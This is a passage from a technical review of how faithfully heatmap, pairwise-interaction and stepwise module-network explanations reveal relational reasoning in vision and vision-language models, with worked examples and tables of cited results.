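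The heatmaps are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that CLIP processes objects, colours and relations separately and fails to bind them together, though the conclusion may be right. A Grad-CAM heatmap shows which parts of an image raise a score, even when the score is low. A red square partly matches "a green square", so it could slightly raise the score for that caption even in a model that binds colours to shapes correctly. Comparing the scores themselves would be more useful, because it would be a real sign of confusion if CLIP scored "a green square" nearly as high as "a green circle".

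The second example is even harder to interpret. "A dog behind a pot" is about two objects, so a good heatmap should highlight both. Only the highlighting in the background is unexpected, and the researchers' remark about background patches offers a benign explanation for it. "A pot behind a dog" would have been a good control, since getting the same heatmap for both captions would at least show that the heatmap ignores the direction of the relation.

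This part of the study is qualitative. It covers four captions, involves no question answering, and does not measure how often the maps look like this. The researchers then examined 24,576 individual neurons in CLIP and found that some respond to several features. One, for example, responds to circles, squares and the colour pink. Pairs of features that shared more neurons were easier to confuse, but the researchers describe the correlation as weak.

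### Do well-placed maps go with right answers?

It is unclear whether a multimodal model is more likely to answer a spatial question correctly when its heatmap covers both objects. The best studies of this use attention maps rather than Grad-CAM, and their results conflict.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a strong link in *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*. They asked LLaVA-1.5 questions such as "Where is the beer bottle in relation to the armchair?", with the options left, right, on and under. Each of the 406 images showed one small and one large object on a clean background. An object detector drew boxes around the two objects, and the researchers measured how much the model's attention overlapped with the boxes.

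At layer 17, the overlap distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.948, meaning that a randomly chosen right answer has greater overlap than a randomly chosen wrong one about 95% of the time. At layer 1, the AUROC was 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The overlap was less closely linked to correctness on some other sets of images, which Chen and colleagues attribute largely to mistakes by the object detector.

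The high figure may have another explanation. The model was more accurate when the correct answer was "left" or "right" than when it was "on" or "under". Its overall accuracy was 60.3%, but it did not get all four arrangements right for any set of objects. A bottle under an armchair also looks different from a bottle beside one, so attention may overlap less with the boxes in the arrangements that the model usually gets wrong. The overlap would then predict the type of arrangement, and only indirectly whether the answer is right. Calculating the AUROC separately for each relation would show whether this explanation is correct.

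Chen and colleagues also changed the attention directly, which gives better evidence that it matters. They spread it out when the model was unsure and sharpened it when the model was confident. Accuracy on the same kind of image rose from 60.3% to 84.9%, but on ordinary photographs of two objects from the COCO dataset it rose only from 58.2% to 59.9%. Increasing the attention to the whole image did not help.

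In *R3Sieve*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the mistakes four newer models made on V\*Bench, which tests models on small objects in high-resolution photographs. It includes 54 spatial questions for which people had drawn boxes around both objects. They counted an object as covered if the top 10% of attention cells filled at least half of its box and the attention there was at least twice the image's average. Both objects had to be covered in the same layer.

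| Model | Wrong answers out of 54 | Wrong answers with both objects covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 15 | 9 (60.0%) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13 | 10 (76.9%) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 13 | 8 (61.5%) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 15 | 10 (66.7%) |

In about two thirds of the mistakes, the model's attention had covered both objects. This criterion is generous, because covering them in any one of 36 layers is enough. Cao and colleagues also plot coverage for right answers but do not give a matching count for these 54 questions, so coverage could be more common among right answers. Even so, a viewer who takes a map that covers both objects as proof of a right answer will often be wrong.

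Some of the mistakes may come from the order of the answer options. In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B enlarged pictures of both objects along with the whole photograph, and it answered 38 of the 54 questions correctly. When they combined its answers over every possible order of the options, it got 43 right. The order of the options is not part of the image, so no heatmap could reveal this kind of error.

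*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) describes an even clearer case, using spatial questions that a model answered correctly with two options and incorrectly when a third was added. The attention maps for the right and wrong answers were nearly the same, and both focused on the two objects. When the answer was wrong, a simple classifier could still read the true relation from the model's internal state, so the extra option changed how the model used that information rather than removing it.

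*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) also shows models answering some spatial questions wrongly even when they focused on the most relevant regions. But Gong and colleagues report a general positive correlation between well-placed heatmaps and right answers, though not specifically for spatial questions.

Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, asked whether models answer correctly more often when their attention is concentrated. Across 3,090 questions, including 1,000 spatial ones, the correlation between the number of separate attention clusters and correctness was 0.001. Attention can be concentrated on the wrong object, so this result does not contradict Chen and colleagues. Concentrated attention may also help with only some questions. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention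 was scattered for about 22% of one model's correct answers, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it is a rainy day.

Attention still matters to the answer. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma. Giving the same answer when asked repeatedly was a much better sign that the model was right (a correlation of 0.429 with correctness).

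### What carries over from convolutional networks

The arguments that depend only on the mathematics also apply to transformers. A heatmap with one number per patch still cannot show whether a model needs both objects together or adds up separate evidence from each. Attention weights contain information about pairs of patches, and some researchers have built pairwise explanations for CLIP, but Grad-CAM scores only individual patches. Averaging gradients can still make the heatmap highlight the wrong one of two similar objects, and the ReLU still removes evidence against the answer.

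Grid resolution is less of a limitation in LLaVA-1.5, whose grid has 576 cells, compared with 49 in the Relation Network that Arras and colleagues tested. Its heatmaps can therefore separate objects that are close together, but only if each token still mainly represents its own patch.

The experimental results are less certain to carry over. Grad-CAM's low scores on CLEVR-XAI came from one convolutional network. The LXMERT test gave a similar result but did not use masks of the relevant objects. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the CLEVR-XAI test with Grad-CAM on a multimodal language model. It is also unknown whether Grad-CAM heatmaps, as opposed to attention maps, differ between right and wrong answers to relational questions.

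Outsiders cannot run these tests on many of the most widely used models, because Grad-CAM needs the model's gradients and companies do not provide them for closed models. *AnswerMap* includes heatmaps for one closed model, GPT-6-sol, because the paper's method needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

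## Explanations that show pairs of regions or steps of reasoning

Researchers have tried two main alternatives to a single heatmap. Some methods score pairs of regions, or pairs of a region and a word, to show which parts of the input matter together. Others use a network that answers in steps and produces a map for each step. Pair scores can reveal an interaction that a single heatmap hides, but they don't show what the relation is. In the stepwise methods, a step is labeled with the relation, although the label may not match what the network computes.

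### How Taylor-CAM extends Grad-CAM

Taylor-CAM, which Lerman and colleagues tested against Grad-CAM, measures how much the importance of one region changes when another region changes. Their motivating example is a driver who sees a yield sign and a passing car. If the road were empty, the same sign would no longer mean "stop".

Let $x_{ip}$ be the value of feature $p$ in region $i$, and let $F$ be the part of the network that turns these values into an answer score. Without its constant and its ReLU, Grad-CAM gives region $i$ the importance

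$$I_i = \sum_p x_{ip} \sum_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{kp}}$$

The inner sum adds up the gradients for feature $p$ over all regions $k$, and this is Grad-CAM's weight for the feature. Taylor-CAM differentiates the importance with respect to every feature $m$ of a second region $j$ and adds up the results:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_m \frac{\partial I_i}{\partial x_{jm}} = \sum_{m,p} x_{ip} \sum_k \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_{kp}\,\partial x_{jm}}$$

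The last step works because $x_{ip}$ belongs to region $i$ and stays fixed when region $j$ changes. Taylor-CAM then squares $S_{ij}$, because a rise and a fall in importance both count as an interaction. Differentiating again with respect to a third region gives a score for triples, and further derivatives give scores for larger groups.

Lerman and colleagues found that the method worked as well, and often better, when they dropped the sum over $k$ and used only the gradients at region $i$. HiResCAM makes the same change to Grad-CAM, and it should help here for the same reason.

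### The product and the sum again

Grad-CAM gave the same heatmap for a score of $a \times b$, which requires both a pink square and a green circle, and a score of $a + b$, which adds separate support from each. Taylor-CAM can distinguish the two scores. Suppose the scene has three regions: the square, the circle and a patch of empty floor. The first feature is 1 at the square, the second is 1 at the circle, and both are 0 elsewhere. The table shows $S_{ij}$ for the version without the sum over $k$.

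| Region whose importance we measure | Region that changes | Score $a \times b$ | Score $a + b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Circle | 1 | 0 |
| Circle | Square | 1 | 0 |
| Square | Floor | 1 | 0 |
| Floor | Square | 0 | 0 |

The sum gives zero everywhere because its second derivatives are all zero. The product gives 1 for the square and the circle in both directions.

In the third row, the square also interacts with the empty floor, because a green circle appearing there would make the square more important. When we add the two directions, as Lerman and colleagues do for display, the square-circle pair gets 2 and the square-floor pair gets 1. The correct pair still ranks first, but a viewer shown the top four pairs could easily see some that join an object to the background.

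### Yield or go

Lerman and colleagues applied Taylor-CAM to their network for detecting a car together with a yield sign (a red triangle). It highlighted pairs of cars, which led them to suspect that the network had learned a shortcut of outputting "stop" if there was a car but no red car. A heatmap showing the cars in warm colors would indicate that cars matter, but it would give less reason to suspect that the network was comparing them with each other.

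The pairs suggest that the network uses this shortcut, but they do not prove it. A simple test would be to show the network cars of various colours and no red objects. The correct output is "go", but a network that relies on the shortcut would output "stop".

When the correct output was "go", Taylor-CAM mostly showed either no interactions or pairs of neighbouring regions around one object. Lerman and colleagues noticed similar pairs in the Relation Network, so they changed its design to process each region together with the question before comparing regions, which improved its accuracy. The pairs helped the researchers debug the network, but that doesn't mean other viewers can interpret them.

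Lerman and colleagues also tested Taylor-CAM on photographs, using a network that had to detect whether a car and a person were both present. Taylor-CAM often paired the two correctly, but the network overfitted its training data, and they considered the result somewhat inconclusive.

### Where Taylor-CAM breaks down

Taylor-CAM misses an interaction when changing one of the objects leaves the answer the same, as in the earlier example of two blue circles far from the pink square. It also measures only the effect of very small changes to an object's features, while relational questions are about larger changes, such as turning a circle into a square or moving it across the image.

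The computation required grows quickly with the number of regions in a group. A grid of 64 cells has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, while the 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 form 165,600 pairs and about 32 million triples. Explaining pairs in a Relation Network is practical, since no explanation took more than a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

A more serious problem is that many networks have no useful second derivatives. If a network consists of convolutions, fully connected layers and ReLUs, its score is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, even if the answer depends on two objects together.

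One remedy is to replace the ReLUs with a smooth function such as GELU (Gaussian error linear unit), which Lerman and colleagues do for networks that predict a quantity. For classification, they rely on the softmax, which is smooth but creates interactions of its own. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the one we are not explaining has a score of 0. If we apply Taylor-CAM to the probability instead of the score, the squared value for the pair (square, circle) is about 0.026 for $a + b$ and only 0.0002 for $a \times b$, so the plain sum now appears to have the stronger interaction.

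It is unclear whether this affected the published results for relational questions. In the photograph experiment, Lerman and colleagues removed a layer that averages each feature map, reasoning that it yields no higher-order derivatives. That is true for derivatives of the score but not of the probability, so they may have differentiated the score in that experiment. Users of Taylor-CAM should check which output it explains and whether the network before that output is smooth.

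### GLIDER and Archipelago

GLIDER, the other pairwise method in the guessing study, comes from work on recommender systems. *Feature Interaction Interpretability* (2020) introduced it to find interactions in models whose internals are unavailable. GLIDER changes the input many times, records the model's outputs and trains a small network to imitate them. It then looks for interactions in the small network, whose smooth functions have usable second derivatives. The original model can therefore have any design, but the results depend on how well the small network imitates it. The paper also warns that unrealistic changes to the input can produce false interactions, a particular concern for images with pieces missing.

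Lerman and colleagues compared GLIDER with T-NID, their version of the second-derivative approach for tables of numbers. They trained networks to imitate ten formulas with known interactions and checked whether each method ranked the true pairs above the others. T-NID scored 0.975 on average and GLIDER 0.892, where 1 is a perfect ranking. This is good evidence that second derivatives can find interactions in a suitable network, but the inputs were ten numbers, not regions of an image.

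GLIDER detects interactions but doesn't measure how much they contribute to the output. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced Archipelago, which does. It scores a group of features by taking the model's output with everything else replaced by a neutral background, then subtracting the output for the background alone. In our example, the square and the circle together score 1 for the product and 2 for the sum, while each object alone scores 0 for the product and 1 for the sum. The group's score exceeds the total for its members only for the product, where the two objects interact. *H-Sets* (2026) continues this work for image classifiers, using second derivatives to find sets of features that interact.

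### Pairs of words and image patches in CLIP

Most newer work on pairs concerns CLIP and similar models. CLIP's score is the dot product of an image embedding and a caption embedding, so it depends on interactions between the two by design. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) divides this score among pairs, each made up of a caption word and an image patch.

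Let $f(a,b)$ be the score for image $a$ and caption $b$, and let $r_a$ and $r_b$ be a black image and an empty caption. The method starts from

$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

This removes whatever the image or the caption contributes alone. With the square and the circle as the two inputs, the expression gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for the product and $2 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$ for the sum. Moeller and colleagues then split the total among the pairs, using gradients averaged over 50 steps between the blank inputs and the real ones. Averaging over the path avoids Taylor-CAM's dependence on tiny changes. The method also multiplies by what is present in each input, so a patch that looks like the blank reference gets zero.

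They tested whether the patch most strongly linked to an object's name fell inside a box people had drawn around the object. They also removed patches in order of importance and measured the area under the curve of CLIP's score. A good ranking should give a small area. Interaction-CAM, the main competing method, is a second-order version of Grad-CAM for CLIP and a special case of their method. The table shows results for one of OpenAI's CLIP models on COCO photographs.

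| Method | Top patch inside the box | Area after removing patches |
|---|---|---|
| Moeller and colleagues' method | 79.0% | 16.33 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 21.04 |
| Random order | – | 20.47 |

Interaction-CAM, a pairwise version of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than a random order on the removal test. Extending Grad-CAM to pairs therefore does not guarantee a faithful explanation, although this result was measured on CLIP and may not hold for a Relation Network.

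Each pair's attribution also has a sign, which Taylor-CAM loses by squaring. In photographs with two different objects, the link between a name and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the link to the other object was negative in 65.6%. About half of the worst failures came from scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as baseball courts and bathrooms. Moeller and colleagues caution that the attributions are approximate and not guaranteed to be faithful. They compute the attributions at a late layer, where each patch already contains information from other patches.

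For relational questions, the method's main drawback is that it does not score two regions of the same image as a pair. For example, it can link the word "dog" to the dog and the word "pot" to the pot, but it cannot link the dog to the pot.

### Pairs from hiding parts of the input

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, include pairs of patches as well. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random sets of patches and words, records the score each time, and fits a formula to the results. If $M$ is the set of parts left visible, the formula is

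$$\hat{\nu}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

Each $e_i$ is the effect of one part alone, and $e_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having two parts together. With the square and the circle as the only parts, the product scores 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so the best fit is $e_{12} = 1$ with everything else zero. The sum scores 0 with neither object, 1 with either alone and 2 with both, so each object has an effect of 1 and the pair has an effect of 0. FIxLIP needs no gradients, so it works on networks with ReLUs.

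Hiding most of an image produces an input unlike any the model has encountered, so the user can choose how many parts stay visible on average. The number of pairs is another difficulty, since an image of 196 patches with a caption of 30 word pieces has 25,425. Baniecki and colleagues evaluated up to about two million combinations of masked images and captions for each explanation. They save time by encoding each masked image and caption once and reusing the encodings in many combinations. For larger inputs, they can keep only the 72 most important parts, which form 2,556 pairs. A single heatmap for CLIP takes about a second.

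In one test, they joined four photographs into one image and wrote a caption that named one to four of the objects. A good explanation should link each name positively to its own photograph and negatively to the rest. The table shows the share of the explanation that fit this pattern, averaged over 500 inputs. A random explanation would score 0.25.

| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
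|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, one gradient-based map | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values, one map | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Moeller and colleagues' method | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, mostly visible inputs | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The single maps' scores fall almost to chance with four objects. This is partly due to the test's design, since a map with one number per patch cannot show which name a patch belongs to. Baniecki and colleagues present the test as a sanity check, which seems right. Moeller and colleagues' method does best with several objects but does poorly at finding which sets of words and patches raise or lower the model's score. Baniecki and colleagues attribute this weakness to the method ignoring the effects of individual words and patches, and of pairs of patches within the image.

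One of their examples shows how pairs can expose a mistake. The model linked the word "doll" most strongly to a patch with the printed word "dollar", so it had matched the spelling rather than the toy. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies FIxLIP to BiomedCLIP, a medical model related to CLIP.

None of these tests involves answering a relational question. Even a perfect pairwise method would leave out part of the explanation, because a strong link between the pink square and the circle shows only that they matter together. The same link could appear for "closest" and "furthest", so the viewer would have to work out the relation from the layout.

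### One map for each step

A neural module network answers a question through a chain of small networks, called modules, each with its own job. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, built one for CLEVR in which most modules pass on only a mask, a map of values between 0 and 1 that marks places in the image. To find the colour of a cube that stands to the right of a large metal sphere, the network runs through a chain like this:

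1. Mark the large things.
2. Among these, mark the metal ones.
3. Among these, mark the sphere.
4. Mark the area to its right.
5. In this area, mark the cube.
6. Read off its colour.

Each of the first five steps produces a mask that a viewer can check. If the mask after step 3 is on the wrong sphere, the network failed to find the starting object. If that mask is correct but the next one covers the area to the left, the network got the relation wrong. A Grad-CAM heatmap would at best highlight the sphere and the cube, without showing their order or the relation "right".

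CLEVR has no questions about distance, so the pink-square question would need an extra module. The chain would then mark the pink square, mark the object furthest from it and report that object's shape. The first mask would identify the object of interest, and the label on the second would distinguish "furthest" from "closest".

This network reached 99.1% accuracy on CLEVR, compared with 95.5% for the Relation Network, and its masks helped Mascharka and colleagues improve it. Early masks had faint values on the background, which later modules had learned to ignore. The researchers added a small penalty for marking anything unnecessarily, then used a finer grid of 28 by 28 cells. They compared the marked regions with the true objects in 1,000 new images. The share of marked regions on the right objects rose from 0.41 to 0.98, and the share of right objects that were marked rose from 0.86 to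 0.99.

The check covered only modules that detect a property, such as "metal". The masks from the modules for "left of" and "same colour" look convincing in the published examples, but have no scores. The modules that identify a colour or compare two objects produce no mask, so for "Are the cube and the metal sphere the same size?", the viewer can see that the network found both objects but not how it compared them.

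Grad-CAM-style maps do not reliably show what each step of an ordinary module network does. In an older network, Mascharka and colleagues made gradient-based maps for a step that should have marked a brown cylinder. The maps were unreliable, and they changed when the final step was to identify size instead of colour, even though the step being explained was the same. Gradients flow back from the answer, so a map of an early step also depends on the steps after it.

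Readable steps require a special architecture with modules chosen in advance. Mascharka and colleagues also trained their modules with the correct program for every question. CLEVR supplies these programs, but ordinary photographs and questions don't come with them. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, reduced the need for these programs by letting the network learn which module to use at each step. The network blends the outputs of all the modules at first and usually settles on one. Its accuracy on CLEVR was 93.0% without example programs and 96.5% with them.

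### When a module does not do what its label says

The label on a step comes from the question, so it doesn't prove what the module computes. A module labelled "furthest" could mark the closest shape, or mark nothing useful while a later module finds the furthest one. The imaginary program that writes "furthest" next to the pink square without consulting the network has the same weakness.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network's modules do not always perform their intended steps. The network had to decide whether a sentence correctly described two photographs. For "All the dogs are black", one module should find all the dogs and the next should keep only the black ones. In one example, the first module missed a dog because it had merged the two steps, but the network still gave the right answer.

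They measured the problem by drawing the correct boxes for every step in 536 examples and comparing them with the boxes the modules chose. The score in the table combines the share of chosen boxes that were correct with the share of correct boxes that the modules found. The best possible score was 0.89, because the object detector did not propose a suitable box for every object.

| Version of the network | Accuracy | Score for the steps |
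|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by simple addition | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counting, extra training and isolated words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version had the least faithful steps. Its counting module received the image features, so it could do the other modules' work as well as its own. A more restricted counting module forced the earlier modules to find the right objects. Training the modules on simpler questions with known boxes also made the steps more faithful, as did hiding the rest of the sentence from each module. With the full sentence available, a module that should find all the llamas could use the context to select only the ones that were eating.

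The modules for relations remained weak. In the best version, the module that moves from one object to a related one scored only 0.21 out of a possible 0.75. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that small objects partly explain the low score. Still, a relational explanation depends on this step, and a viewer could not have trusted the module's map in this network.

Current vision-language models do not have labelled modules, but many write out their reasoning. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) shows both pairs and steps for these models. It estimates how much each earlier token, from the image or the text, contributes to each later one, then follows these contributions through the written reasoning to the answer. In principle, this could show that a patch with the pink square influenced a sentence about distance, which in turn influenced the word "circle". Even then, the model may have compared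 the distances in a way the sentence does not describe, or not compared them at all.

### Do people understand pairs or steps better?

The guessing study by Lerman and colleagues is the most direct evidence that showing pairs of regions helps. Participants identified relational questions much more often with Taylor-CAM than with Grad-CAM. But there were only ten participants, they couldn't see the question, and GLIDER, which also shows pairs, barely helped.

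*MultiViz* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested pairs that link a word to parts of the image, with the question visible. The tool takes a word such as "birds" and uses second derivatives to highlight the parts of the image that interact with it. Participants tried to predict the answers of LXMERT, the VQA transformer discussed earlier. They were right 55.0% of the time with separate importance maps for the words and the image, 65.0% when they also saw the word-image pairs, and 81.7% with further information about the model's internal features and how it combined them.

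Each of these figures comes from only three people, so the ten-point gain from pairs could easily be due to chance. Baniecki and colleagues cite this work as showing that people need pairs to understand such models, but three people per group are too few to establish that. They did not test FIxLIP with users and suggest studying its usability in future work. Moeller and colleagues did not test their method with users either.

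Hu and colleagues used CLEVR to study how well people understand a network's steps of reasoning. They compared their module network with MAC, a more accurate network that also produces a map at each step but has no labelled modules. Participants rated how clearly they understood the steps, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In a separate task, participants used the steps to judge whether the network's answer was right, without seeing the answer. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

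| Network | Clarity | Correct judgements | Accuracy on CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, trained with example programs | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Modules, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People found the labelled steps much clearer, but this did not reliably help them spot mistakes. They did clearly better than chance only with the network trained without example programs, and its lead over MAC is within the margin of error. They did worst with the network whose steps were clearest. Hu and colleagues suspect that this network had learned to imitate the example programs without solving the questions that way, which would fit what Subramanian and colleagues later found.

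None of the groups in this study saw a single heatmap. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have compared how well a Grad-CAM heatmap, a set of pairs of regions and a series of labelled steps help people predict the network's mistakes on the same relational questions.
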